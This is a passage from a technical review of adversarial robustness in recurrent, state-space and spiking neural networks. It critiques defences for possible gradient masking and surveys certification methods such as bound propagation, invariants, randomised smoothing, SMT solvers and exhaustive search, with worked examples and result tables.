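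Luu's results strengthen the suspicion. He compared several undefended spiking network designs. On CIFAR-10, the 50-layer SEW-ResNet50 had a clean accuracy of only 73.3%, but it kept 40.6% under seven-step PGD, far above RAT's 22.7%. On CIFAR-100 it kept 16.0%, against RAT's 11.3%. Luu attributes this robustness to these networks' naturally sparse input gradients. When he changed the design to make the gradients denser, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell.

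Masking would produce the same pattern, because a denser gradient also makes PGD work better. To rule it out, Luu fixed the random seeds and checked that the size of the gradient was well defined. These checks exclude random or undefined gradients, but a well-defined gradient can still point in the wrong direction. Luu suspected that obfuscated gradients had affected the benchmark. The input encoding may also have contributed. His networks used phase coding, in which a spike's value halves at each step, like the digits of a binary number, and small changes in brightness can switch these digits abruptly.

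Wang and colleagues' test makes real robustness of that size hard to believe. They attacked a smaller network from the same SEW-ResNet family, and even with adversarial training it kept only about 11.6%. The encoding and neurons differed, so this isn't proof, but I expect most of the 40.6% to disappear under an attack with an adapted surrogate and a few hundred steps.

Liu and colleagues checked their defence more thoroughly. On the 11-layer network, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 33.7% with the training surrogate, 30.5% with their combination of gradients, and 27.1% when they tried 30 different surrogate widths for each image. Plain adversarial training fell from 21.3% to 16.2% across the same attacks, so the sparse-gradient network still led by about 11 points under the strongest one. Transferred attacks did less damage than white-box ones, as expected when gradients are not masked. Jiang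 and colleagues report that MPD-SGR passed five standard checks for gradient masking, similar to those described earlier, but none of the five involves changing the surrogate, the most important check for MPD-SGR.

Tests with random noise offer some independent evidence, because the noise is generated without gradients and so gradient masking can't affect the result. With uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, the gradient penalty raised the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' network on CIFAR-10 from 67.5% to 86.3%. With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100, MPD-SGR kept 53.0% accuracy, compared with 24.7% for a network that used only RAT's weight penalty. So both methods make the network less sensitive, although resistance to noise is a much weaker property than resistance to an attacker.

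The evidence suggests that combining sparse gradients with adversarial training gives a modest real benefit. In the common test, the combination's apparent robustness fell by 16 points under the stronger attack, more than any other defence's, but it still finished about 11 points ahead of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. There is no comparable result for sparse gradients alone, whether natural or trained. The only evidence of a benefit is the 8.3% accuracy that remained in Liu and colleagues' test after just ten steps of APGD.

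### The cost in clean accuracy

Liu and colleagues name the loss of clean accuracy as the main limitation of their method. On CIFAR-100, adding both adversarial training and the gradient penalty lowered the 16-layer network's clean accuracy from 74.6% to 60.4% and raised its robust accuracy under APGD from zero to 13.3%, so the loss was about as large as the gain. TGO lowered clean accuracy by about four points compared with adversarial training alone. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, MPD-SGR barely reduced clean accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 its clean accuracy was slightly higher than RAT's (69.6% against 69.4%). That would be a remarkable result if MPD-SGR's robustness survived a stronger attack.

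Whether a defence is worth its cost depends on how often attacks occur. If a share $q$ of inputs is under attack, overall accuracy is

$$(1-q) \times \text{clean accuracy} + q \times \text{robust accuracy}$$

On Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures, the doubly defended network makes fewer errors than the undefended one only if more than about 22% of inputs are attacked. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, sparse gradients do better than TRADES on CIFAR-10 only when more than about 55% of inputs are attacked, so by this measure TRADES is the better choice for most uses even though it ranks second under attack. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If an attacker could steer a machine into a person, a few errors chosen by the attacker may matter more than many random ones, and the threshold would be much lower.

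## Mathematical proofs of robustness for recurrent networks

Unlike the attack tests above, a certificate covers every attack within a given attack budget. The program that searches for a certificate, called a verifier, starts with a set containing every input the attacker may choose. It then computes a set containing every hidden state the network could reach after the first time step, uses that set to compute one for the second step, and so on. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the final set, no attack within the budget can change the network's answer.

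These sets are usually larger than the true range of states. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) note in *POPQORN* that finding the smallest harmful change is NP-hard for networks of ReLU neurons (which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise), so no known method does it efficiently in general. A proof based on a larger set is still valid, because the set contains every reachable state. But the set may also contain states that no attack can produce, and if any of those give a wrong answer, the verifier has to return "unknown". An input without a certificate may therefore still be robust.

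### Why simple bounds grow over time

The cheapest set is a box, which gives each entry of the state a lower and an upper limit. Interval bound propagation computes a new box at every step. If the state follows $h_t = M h_{t-1}$ and each entry may be off by up to $r$, the new limits come from

$$r_t = |M|\, r_{t-1}$$

where $|M|$ is the matrix $M$ with all its minus signs removed. Removing the signs causes the trouble, because effects that would have cancelled now add up.

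Take a state with two entries that each step rotates by 45 degrees and shrinks by a factor of 0.9:

$$M = 0.9 \begin{pmatrix} \cos 45^\circ & -\sin 45^\circ \\ \sin 45^\circ & \cos 45^\circ \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.636 & -0.636 \\ 0.636 & 0.636 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose an attacker can shift each entry of the initial state by up to 0.1.

| Step | Largest possible shift of an entry | Interval bound |
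|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.162 |
| 4 | 0.066 | 0.262 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 12.4 |

The distance between any two states shrinks by 10% per step, to about 12% of its original size after 20 steps, but the interval bound grows by a factor of 1.27 per step, to about 125 times its original size. After the first step, the square of possible states stands on one corner, so half of the smallest upright box around it contains no possible states. The verifier keeps only the box, so at the next step it rotates the whole box, including the empty half, and puts a still larger one around the result.

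Xie and Alanwar found the same effect in trained LSTMs and GRUs that process film reviews. For the median review, small differences between states shrank as the network processed more words, while the interval bounds grew by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per word. When the attacker could change only one word, at least 128 words before the end, the interval bounds certified none of the reviews.

### Linear bounds

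The growth in the example disappears if the verifier keeps the formula instead of the box. Twenty rotations by 45 degrees add up to two and a half turns, so the final state is −0.12 times the initial one. Computing the limits once, at the end, gives the exact answer of 0.012.

Ko and colleagues extended this idea to networks with curved functions such as tanh. Between the lowest and highest value that a neuron's input can take, their method, POPQORN, places one straight line above the curve and one below it. It then starts at the output and replaces each neuron by whichever line keeps the bound valid, one time step after another, until only the inputs are left. The score $F_j$ of class $j$ then satisfies

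$$F_j(X) \le b + \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \cdot x_t \le b + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(a_t \cdot x_t^0 + \varepsilon \|a_t\|_q\big)$$

where $x_t^0$ is the clean input at step $t$, and $a_t$ and $b$ come from the weights and the chosen lines. If the attacker may change every number by up to $\varepsilon$, then $\|a_t\|_q$ is the sum of the sizes of the entries of $a_t$. A matching formula gives a lower bound. The input has a certificate if the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bounds for all the others.

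The remaining error comes from the gap between the lines. For a ReLU neuron whose input lies between $-r$ and $r$, two parallel lines are $r/2$ apart. This gap widens the range of the next state, which widens the gaps at the next step. (In a spiking neuron, the lines are at least a full spike apart at the threshold, however narrow the range.)

LSTMs are harder to certify because their gates multiply two curved functions, as in $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped sigmoid function. POPQORN bounds each product between two planes, which it finds by a slow gradient-based optimisation. In a later test on an LSTM with 32 units that read handwritten digits in seven slices, POPQORN took an average of 2,160 seconds per image to find the largest budget it could certify for the first slice alone.

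### Planes from linear programming

That test comes from *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a faster way to choose the planes. The paper's verifier, PROVER, samples 100 points on the surface $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ and uses linear programming to find the plane that lies as close as possible below all of them. Because the surface may dip below the plane between samples, PROVER then calculates the deepest dip exactly and lowers the plane by that amount. It finds this dip by checking the corners, the edges and the points where the slope of the difference between the surface and the plane is zero.

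The plane that fits one neuron best isn't always best for the final proof. A second version computes five valid planes per bound, from samples in different parts of the region, and uses gradient descent to find the mixture that gives the best certificate. In a small worked example by Ryou and colleagues, this raised the lower bound on the correct class's lead from −0.11 to 0.01, which is just above the zero needed for a certificate.

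On the seven-slice LSTM, both versions certified larger budgets than POPQORN. The first took 65 seconds per image and the second took 348 for the same search. When Ryou and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel in every slice by up to 0.01, the second version certified 91% of correctly classified images cut into four slices and 63% of those cut into seven. At least part of this drop must come from error that builds up over time rather than from a weaker network. The verifier also handled the largest recurrent network in any of these studies, an LSTM with four layers of 256 units that recognises movements from motion sensors.

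The speech results cover only very small changes to the audio. On a network that recognises 35 spoken words, with two LSTM layers of 50 units, the verifier certified 75% of recordings against changes of up to −110 decibels relative to the recording's peak, and 46% at −100 decibels. In 16-bit audio, a common format, the smallest possible change to a sample is about −90 decibels even for the loudest recording, so any change an attacker makes to such a file exceeds both limits. For a smaller network that recognises digits, the simpler version of the verifier certified 70% of recordings at −80 decibels. Carlini and Wagner's attack on a different recogniser used changes of −31 decibels on average, about 280 times as large.

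### Certificates for changes at every step

Zonotopes are another way to avoid the growing boxes. A zonotope describes the state as a centre plus a sum of error terms,

$$h = \alpha_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i e_i, \qquad -1 \le e_i \le 1$$

and a rotation simply rotates the vectors $\alpha_i$, so no empty corners appear. Each curved function adds a new error term. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), a zonotope verifier called Cert-RNN gave tighter bounds than POPQORN and ran at least 19 times faster.

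Zhang and colleagues' RNN-Guard combines a zonotope with a box. For an input between −2 and 2, the usual zonotope bound on tanh is a slanted band that reaches 1.25, although tanh never exceeds 1. The box cuts the band off at 0.96. The box helps most when the attacker can change every frame, because the ranges are then wide. For an LSTM with 32 units that classifies film reviews, adding the box raised the share of reviews certified from 6.8% to 14.8%. Certifying about 4,800 reviews took 74 seconds with or without the box.

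Ryou and colleagues had already certified LSTMs with every frame changed when Zhang and colleagues called RNN-Guard the first certified defence against multi-frame attacks. The formulas of Ko and colleagues also allow every frame to change. RNN-Guard's larger contribution is a training method that adds the worst loss within the computed bounds to the ordinary training loss. The table compares three ways of training the same kind of LSTM when each number in a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word) can change by up to 0.03.

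| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified | Time per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 44.7% | 0.4% | 9 s |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 76.0% | 62.1% | 0.7% | 153 s |
| RNN-Guard | 73.9% | 67.6% | 65.3% | 3,487 s |

A network's true robust accuracy lies between the certified share and its accuracy under attack. For the adversarially trained LSTM, this could be anything from 0.7% to 62.1%, so the certificate is almost uninformative. For the LSTM trained with RNN-Guard, the range is only about two percentage points. Such certificates are therefore useful mainly for networks trained to be certifiable. This training was about 370 times slower than ordinary training for the LSTM, and it lowered the clean accuracy of a plain recurrent network with 32 units from 75.0% to 67.6%.

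These certificates also provide little assurance against realistic attacks on text, because replacing a word, as Papernot and colleagues did, probably requires a change much larger than the budget of 0.03.

### Splitting uncertain intervals

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) starts from POPQORN's bounds and applies this method to neurons whose input could be positive or negative. Suppose the input of a ReLU neuron lies between −0.04 and 0.09. The two lines that Lin and Hong use to bound the neuron's output are 0.028 apart. If the verifier treats negative and positive inputs separately, the neuron is exactly linear in each case and the gap disappears. The verifier then recomputes the bounds for all later steps, and it certifies the network's input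 only if verification succeeds in both cases.

Each split doubles the number of cases, so Lin and Hong split only the five of these neurons that they estimate contribute most to the correct class's score. They split them in time order, because tighter bounds at an early step also tighten the bounds at later steps. For tanh and sigmoid, splitting at zero makes neither half exact, so they search for the split point that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower bounding lines.

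They tested plain recurrent networks with 16 to 128 units on photographs cut into 8 to 32 steps and on pen strokes of 30 to 45 steps. For each of 50 inputs, they raised the perturbation budget in increments of 0.001 until the linear bounds failed to prove robustness, then tried splitting at that budget. With 64 ReLU units, splitting proved robustness for 32 of 50 photographs at 8 steps but only 12 at 32 steps. For pen strokes with the same kind of network, it succeeded on 10 inputs at 30 steps and 3 at 45. For an LSTM with 8 units, it succeeded on 38 of 49 inputs at two steps and 15 of 50 at seven.

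A rescue may be a very small gain, because it means only that the certified budget can grow by one step of 0.001. Lin and Hong also included inputs that the network had misclassified, so some certificates guarantee only that a wrong answer stays the same. Splitting always took longer than using the linear bounds alone, especially for tanh.

The next table collects the main results. The shares are not directly comparable, because the budgets differ and only PROVER's results exclude inputs that the network had misclassified.

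| Method | Network | Time steps | Budget | Result | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQORN | LSTM, 32 units | 7 | Largest it could certify, first slice only | Smaller budgets than PROVER | 2,160 s |
| PROVER | LSTM, 32 units | 4 | 0.01 per pixel, all slices | 91% certified | 14.5 s |
| PROVER | LSTM, 32 units | 7 | 0.01 per pixel, all slices | 63% certified | 32.1 s |
| RNN-Guard, with its own training | LSTM, 32 units | One per word | 0.03 per embedding entry, all words | 65.3% certified | About 0.015 s |
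| Splitting | Plain ReLU, 64 units | 32 | Where linear bounds first fail | 12 of 50 rescued | Longer than linear bounds |

### Guarantees that do not depend on length

All the methods so far unroll the network for a fixed number of steps. A guarantee for any number of steps needs an invariant, a set of states that the network can't leave once inside. In the rotation example, suppose the attacker can also push the state by up to 0.05 in any direction at every step. A disk of radius 0.5 is an invariant, because $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5$. The interval calculation can't show that any box centred on zero is an invariant, because its bound grows by 27% per step even without the push.

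Jacoby, Barrett and Katz applied invariants to recurrent networks in 2020, using a program that searches for the invariants automatically. Ryou and colleagues point out that the method works for plain ReLU networks but not for LSTMs. Xie and Alanwar add that the invariants hold only up to a number of steps fixed in advance.

#### Stable by construction

An engineer can also restrict the weights so that every possible network is stable. For a plain network $h_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b)$, the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. If $U$ stretches no vector by more than $\rho < 1$, and the attacker changes each input by a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$, the clean state $h_t$ and the attacked state $\tilde h_t$ satisfy

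$$\|\tilde h_t - h_t\| \le \rho\,\|\tilde h_{t-1} - h_{t-1}\| + \|W\|\,\varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|\tilde h_t - h_t\| \le \frac{\|W\|\,\varepsilon}{1-\rho}$$

for all time, provided both start from the same state. This is the opposite of the condition under which Deka and colleagues proved that an attacker can drive two states apart. The bound holds for every input, not only for tested ones. But a network with $\rho = 0.9$ forgets half of any difference in about seven steps. Remembering something for a thousand steps needs a $\rho$ of about 0.999, and the bound is then 100 times looser.

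Recurrent equilibrium networks, which Revay, Wang and Manchester introduced in 2021, allow more flexible designs. At each step the network solves an equation for its neurons' outputs. The engineer trains free parameters, and a formula turns them into weights that always satisfy a stability condition. The engineer can also fix a Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ in advance, which limits how much the outputs $y_t$ respond to any change in the inputs:

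$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\tilde y_t - y_t\|^2} \;\le\; \gamma\,\sqrt{\sum_t \|\tilde x_t - x_t\|^2}$$

If the correct class leads by a margin $m$ at some step, no change with a total size below $m/(\sqrt{2}\,\gamma)$ can alter the answer at that step. With $m = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, this limit is 0.35. The limit is the same for recordings of any length, but it applies to the whole recording, so a change spread evenly must stay below 0.035 per step over 100 steps and 0.0035 per step over 10,000. Against an attacker who can change the input by a fixed amount at each step, this guarantee therefore weakens as the recording gets longer, whereas the contraction bound above does not.

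#### State-space models

A state-space model's update is simple enough to analyse directly, and Xie and Alanwar cite several recent proofs that Mamba's recurrence is stable. Stability here usually means that two runs on the same input converge even if they start from different states. An attacker changes the input, which also changes how fast Mamba's state fades, so stability alone does not certify robustness. Xie and Alanwar also cite a 2026 robustness bound for this type of model, with terms that grow in proportion to the input's length. Another 2026 result certifies a model with fixed parameters by adding a training penalty that makes the state contract, but its author checked it only at a finite length.

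Xie and Alanwar's own certificates, from November 2026, cover perturbed contexts of any length. They start from the observation that intervals work well when the state does not rotate. In Mamba, each entry of the state follows

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad 0 \le a_t < 1$$

so the ends of one interval lead to the ends of the next, with no empty corners. Suppose $a_t$ can be anywhere within $a_r$ of a central value $a_c$, and $u_t$ within $u_r$ of $u_c$. The interval then settles at the centre $c$ with radius $r$:

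$$c = \frac{u_c}{1 - a_c}, \qquad r = \frac{a_r |c| + u_r}{1 - (a_c + a_r)}$$

With the forget factor $a_t$ fixed at 0.9 and the input $u_t$ between 0.95 and 1.05, the interval bounding the state settles at a centre of 10 and a radius of 0.5. If the attacker can also move $a_t$ between 0.88 and 0.92, the radius rises to 3.1, and most of the uncertainty then comes from the attacker's influence on $a_t$.

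Older state-space models such as S4 can have complex-valued states that rotate. Interval bounds failed on two trained models of this kind, soon becoming too large for the computer to represent. Disk-shaped bounds worked on the same models because rotating a disk doesn't change its shape.

The certificates assume that the context before a document consists of copies of one known passage, but the attacker may alter each copy differently. The first certificate covers only the limit of infinitely many copies, and the second covers any number of copies, including zero. For models trained in the ordinary way and an attack budget of $10^{-8}$, which is far too small for any real attack, the first certificate certified 84% to 93.5% of documents and the second certified at most 0.5%.

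Training for the second certificate helped a great deal. Xie and Alanwar let the attacker replace each word with any of up to eight near-synonyms. A small model based on minGRU, a GRU whose gates depend only on the input, reached 83.7% clean accuracy, and 72.2% of documents had certificates for every number of copies. Two of three Mamba training runs with the same method fell below 78% clean accuracy. A more general certificate, which covers any sequence of words from a given list, worked for most documents when the list contained one word but for none when it contained 8 or 64.

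Training on short texts can hide a weakness. An entry of Mamba's state that fades by 0.01% per word reaches 5% of its final level after 512 words. A training loss computed on 512 words therefore reflects little of the attacker's influence on this entry, although that influence can become large in a longer text. Xie and Alanwar prevent this by computing the loss for unlimited contexts or by setting a minimum rate at which the state fades. Faster fading also shortens the model's memory, and the minGRU model with 72.2% certified had no detectable memory of a document after 4,096 further words.

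### What a certificate covers in practice

Most of these certificates apply to one network, one perturbation budget and one input. Retraining the network or rounding its weights to eight bits for a chip creates a new network that needs a new proof. A certified share of 63% among 100 images also has a margin of error of roughly ten points, and it doesn't establish whether the network is robust on the next image. A method that takes 14.5 seconds is too slow to certify each new input as it arrives. The guarantees built into the weights hold for all inputs, so they don't require a separate proof for each one.

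Proofs may also describe a slightly different calculation from the one the network runs. Xie and Alanwar's certificates assume exact arithmetic with real numbers, while a deployed network rounds at every operation. Xie and Alanwar rechecked most of their results to account for rounding in the verifier's calculations, but not in the network's.

The largest LSTM that Ryou and colleagues verified has about two million weights, and Xie and Alanwar's models have two layers of width 64. Both are far smaller than the Mamba language model that Le Mercier and colleagues attacked, which has 2.8 billion weights. Controllers can be small enough to run on a microcontroller, so for them sequence length is probably a tighter limit than network size. Lin and Hong's longest test has 45 steps, which would cover 0.09 seconds of flight at the 500 updates per second of the palm-sized quadcopter described earlier.

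VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, has done little to extend these limits. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list 25 benchmarks, none of which uses recurrent networks. The July 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give the network types for 25 of them, and none is recurrent. Even the benchmark for predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings over time uses convolutional networks. Sasaki et al. describe a sister competition that covers neural controllers together with the systems they steer.

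The tools are less of an obstacle. Three entrants in the 2026 competition, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, list recurrent networks among the types they support. But without shared benchmarks, nobody routinely checks these tools against each other on recurrent networks. In the competition, a valid counterexample from one tool exposes a false proof by another, and a wrong answer loses 150 points while a correct one earns 10. Such checks matter because verifiers contain errors. Before using auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, for their comparisons, Xie and Alanwar had to close two gaps that could have made its bounds invalid.

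## Proofs and exhaustive checks for spiking networks

A verifier can carry ranges of possible values through a spiking network step by step, as it does for a recurrent network, but each threshold can turn a small uncertainty into a large one. The neuron from the earlier examples has a leak of 0.9, a threshold of 1, a weight of 0.5 and an input of 1 at each of the first three steps. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.06, the potential at step 2 lies between 0.893 and 1.007, so the neuron may or may not spike. A verifier using interval bounds then has to allow for both a reset and no reset, which gives a range for step 3 of 0.27 to 1.44, ten times as wide as the range for step 2.

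Most of this range is unreachable. If the neuron spiked at step 2, its potential at step 3 is between 0.37 and 0.44, and if it did not, the potential is between 1.27 and 1.43. The neuron therefore fires exactly once in three steps, whatever the attacker does. But a verifier that uses intervals loses the link between the potential and the reset, so it has to allow for zero, one or two spikes and pass that uncertainty on to the next layer. Splitting every uncertain spike into two cases would give an exact answer, but twenty uncertain spikes produce about a million cases.

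Spikes also make proofs easier, because a binary input can be altered in only finitely many ways. Suppose each pixel of a 28-by-28 image sends one spike, and the attacker may move one spike by one time step. There are at most 1,568 altered inputs, and a computer can run the network on all of them. If the network's answer never changes, the check is a complete proof of robustness for this input and budget, and it doesn't rely on bounds that could be too loose.

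### Bounds adapted to spikes

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, adapted interval and linear bounds to leaky neurons with a hard reset, under the names S-IBP and S-CROWN. Suppose the potential $m$ lies between $m^-$ and $m^+$, with the threshold $\theta$ in between. S-CROWN bounds the spike $s$ by

$$0 \le s \le \frac{m - m^-}{\theta - m^-} \quad \text{if } m^+ \text{ is closer to } \theta, \qquad \frac{m-\theta}{m^+ - \theta} \le s \le 1 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

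The potential that remains after a possible reset is $z = m(1-s)$, and its bounds depend on the spike:

$$(1-s)\,m^- \le z \le (1-s)\,\theta$$

If the neuron spikes, both sides are zero, so these bounds keep some of the connection between spike and reset that plain intervals lose.

Even so, the method does not certify robustness to every perturbation within a budget. For event recordings, it picks cells at random, treats them as uncertain and bounds the output over those cells only. With ten time bins, a budget of 0.5% is about 116 of the 23,120 cells in an N-MNIST recording. There are more than $10^{300}$ ways to choose them, and a bound for one choice does not cover the others. For images, which are converted to spikes by random rate encoding, the bound holds only for one draw of the random numbers. Liang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee robustness for either kind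 of input.

They used the bounds for training instead, on networks with three or four layers that run for ten steps. They computed the bounds over only three steps, since longer runs seemed to make the bounds too loose, and each pass through the data still took 7.7 times as long as in ordinary training. For a convolutional network on 300 handwritten digits, the error under a gradient attack with a budget of 0.19 fell from 50.7% to 13.0%, while the error on clean digits rose from 0.3% to 4.0%. The drop was measured with an attack that predates the adaptive surrogates described above, so it does not show how many digits are truly robust.

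### Averaging over random encodings

Randomised smoothing is a way to get a certificate without analysing the network's neurons. The classifier runs on many noisy copies of an input and gives the most common answer. Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks*, noticed that rate encoding already produces such copies. (*RSC-SNN* (2024) also builds an encoding on randomised smoothing.)

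With a single time step, a pixel of brightness $x_i$ spikes with probability $x_i$. Let $A_i$ be the average probability of some class when the pixel spikes, and $B_i$ the average when it does not. The overall average $g$ is then

$$g = x_i A_i + (1-x_i) B_i, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = A_i - B_i$$

The slope is always between −1 and 1. An attacker who changes the pixels by a total of $\|\delta\|_1$ can therefore shift any class's average by at most that amount, and the top class keeps its place if its lead is more than twice as large. For $T$ time steps, Mukhoty and colleagues prove that the answer stays the same if

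$$\|\delta\|_1 < \frac{p_a - p_b}{2\,T\,3^{T-1}}$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the averages of the top two classes.

The budget shrinks quickly with $T$. At four time steps the divisor $T\,3^{T-1}$ is 108, and the largest budget they tested lets the attacker change one pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale. They certified 37.0% of CIFAR-10 images for VGGSNN at this budget, and 24.5% of images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet for a 34-layer network. They certified up to 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images at smaller budgets, but those budgets are too small to allow any change to an ordinary 8-bit image.

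The factor $3^{T-1}$ turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose each of the $T$ draws for a pixel had its own spike probability. By the single-step argument, the slope for each draw is at most 1 in size, so changing all $T$ probabilities together has a slope of at most $T$. The condition becomes

$$\|\delta\|_1 < \frac{p_a - p_b}{2T}$$

which allows a budget 27 times larger at four steps. The same 37.0% of images would then have certificates against a total change of 28 brightness steps. Mukhoty and colleagues themselves suggest that a tighter bound may exist. The improvement does not make the certificate practical, however. The usual image budget of 8/255 per value allows a total change of 24,576 steps in a CIFAR-10 image.

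The certificate is also statistical. Mukhoty and colleagues ran the network on 110 random encodings of each image and accepted a 1% chance of error per certificate. The guarantee applies to the averaged answer, so it does not cover a low-power device that runs the network only once per image.

### Logic solvers and direct search

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. In *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) expressed a spiking network as conditions for the solver Z3. They added conditions that limit how much the attacker can change the input and require the network's answer to change. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if the solver proves that none exists, the network is robust for that input within that limit. They demonstrated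 the method on MNIST and on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements.

Seong, Kim and Ko (2024), in *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*, timed this approach on rate-encoded digits and found it extremely slow. They then switched to latency encoding, in which each pixel spikes once, earlier if it is brighter, and the first output neuron to spike decides the class. The attacker may shift the spike times $s_n$ by a limited total:

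$$\sum_n |\tilde s_n - s_n| \le \Delta$$

Their neurons have no leak, and the conditions use only each neuron's first spike. A neuron's potential is then the sum of the weights from all neurons that have spiked so far, and the solver doesn't have to handle resets.

The solver still needed about 17,000 seconds on average to prove a digit robust for a network with 20 hidden neurons, five time steps and a limit of $\Delta = 1$. So Seong and colleagues stopped using the solver and ran the network on every shifted input. This direct search gave the same results in 0.17 seconds.

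| Method | Network | Attacker's budget | Result | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-CROWN | Up to 4 layers, bounds over 3 steps | One random choice of cells | No certificate for a whole budget | Used in training |
| Smoothing | VGGSNN, 4 steps | One pixel value by 1/255 | 37.0% certified | 110 network runs |
| Solver, rate encoding | 10 hidden neurons, 5 steps | One flipped spike | 0 of 14 robust | 3,657 s |
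| Solver, latency encoding | 10 hidden neurons, 5 steps | One spike by one step | 11 of 14 robust | 2,660 s |
| Direct search | 10 hidden neurons, 5 steps | One spike by one step | 11 of 14 robust | 0.16 s |
| Direct search | 512 hidden neurons, 256 steps | Total shift of 2 steps | 14 of 14 robust | 1,752 s |

Seong and colleagues prove that latency encoding leaves the attacker exponentially fewer options than rate encoding in runs of eight steps or more. The tests used only five steps, so the proof can't explain why the direct search was fast. Most of the speedup came from searching directly instead of using a solver. A rate-encoded digit with 784 pixels and five steps has only 3,920 possible single-spike flips, which a direct search could probably also check within a second.

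The verdicts are weaker than they look. "Robust" here means that the network's answer stays the same, even if it is wrong, and the two small latency-encoded networks were only 59% and 79% accurate. On clothing images, only 3 and 5 of 14 were robust. With 256 time steps, moving a spike by one step is like changing a pixel by about one brightness level, so the perturbation budget is almost as small as the one for smoothing. The budget is also hard to increase, because raising the limit from one step to two multiplied the running time by about 340. By the same counting, a limit of three would take five days or more per digit.

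Several later projects verify other properties, mostly whether small circuits behave as biologists expect, for example by firing regularly. Yao, De Maria and De Simone (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification*, describe neurons that spike at random and use a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. They call their progress preliminary. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reports that such methods are commonly limited by explosive growth in the number of states.

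In *Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks*, Das (2025) applies an SMT solver to networks whose neurons send only changes in their activity. In *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues adjust the number of time steps to keep a controller's outputs within a safe range, and test this on five benchmark controllers.

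### Every one-count shift of 100 utterances

Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, tested every change in a small neighbourhood and kept all the results, whereas a direct search can stop at the first harmful change. The classifier was a spiking network with 3.3 million weights, based on the published SpikeSCR design. It recognises 35 spoken commands from Spiking Speech Commands, a dataset in which a model of the inner ear turns speech into events. It was 86.08% accurate on the 9,981 validation utterances.

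The network receives event counts in 140 frequency channels and time bins of 5 milliseconds. A permitted change moves one count to the bin before or after, in the same channel. The optimised retiming attacks described earlier can do far more, since they move many events at once. Dikmen chose 100 validation utterances, two or three per command, without looking at the network's answers. One permitted change gives each utterance between 3,633 and 12,014 neighbours, for a total of 725,070.

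| Effect of the move | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 699,250 | 96.44% |
| Correct to wrong | 5,157 | 0.71% |
| Wrong to correct | 9,031 | 1.25% |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 11,632 | 1.60% |

The network classified 84 of the 100 unmodified utterances correctly. One random move in each utterance raises the expected accuracy to 84.54%, because harmful moves lower it by about 0.81 percentage points and corrective moves raise it by about 1.35. An attacker, however, can choose how to move the counts, so corrections in other utterances wouldn't offset the harm. Thirteen of the 84 correctly classified utterances had at least one harmful neighbour, so accuracy against the worst single move is 71%. For the other 71, the audit proves that no single move causes a misclassification.

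The harmful moves were also distributed very unevenly across utterances. Five utterances accounted for 93.21% of them, and two of those five accounted for 68.47%. Another utterance had only one harmful move among 6,941.

Of the moves that left the answer unchanged, 88% still altered the output of the last processing block. When that output changed, the size of the change was almost unrelated to how much the correct class's lead moved (median correlation 0.05). This is a problem for bound propagation, because a verifier would have to track large internal changes that do not affect the answer.

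### What the searches missed

The complete results show how many of the 13 vulnerable utterances a cheaper search would have found. Dikmen compared random sampling with two kinds of informed search. One spent its runs on the quarter of correct utterances with the smallest margin, meaning the smallest gap between the top two class scores. The other ranked the moves in each utterance by surrogate gradient. If $g_{t,f}$ is the gradient of a rival class's lead with respect to the count in bin $t$ and channel $f$, moving a count by $d$ bins should raise that lead by about

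$$g_{t+d,f} - g_{t,f}$$

| Search | Found in 8,400 runs | Found in 84,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 7.61 expected | 10.30 expected |
| Random moves, smallest margins | 9.42 expected | 11.05 expected |
| Gradient, strongest rival | 7 | 11 |
| Gradient and score gap, all 34 rivals | 8 | 11 |

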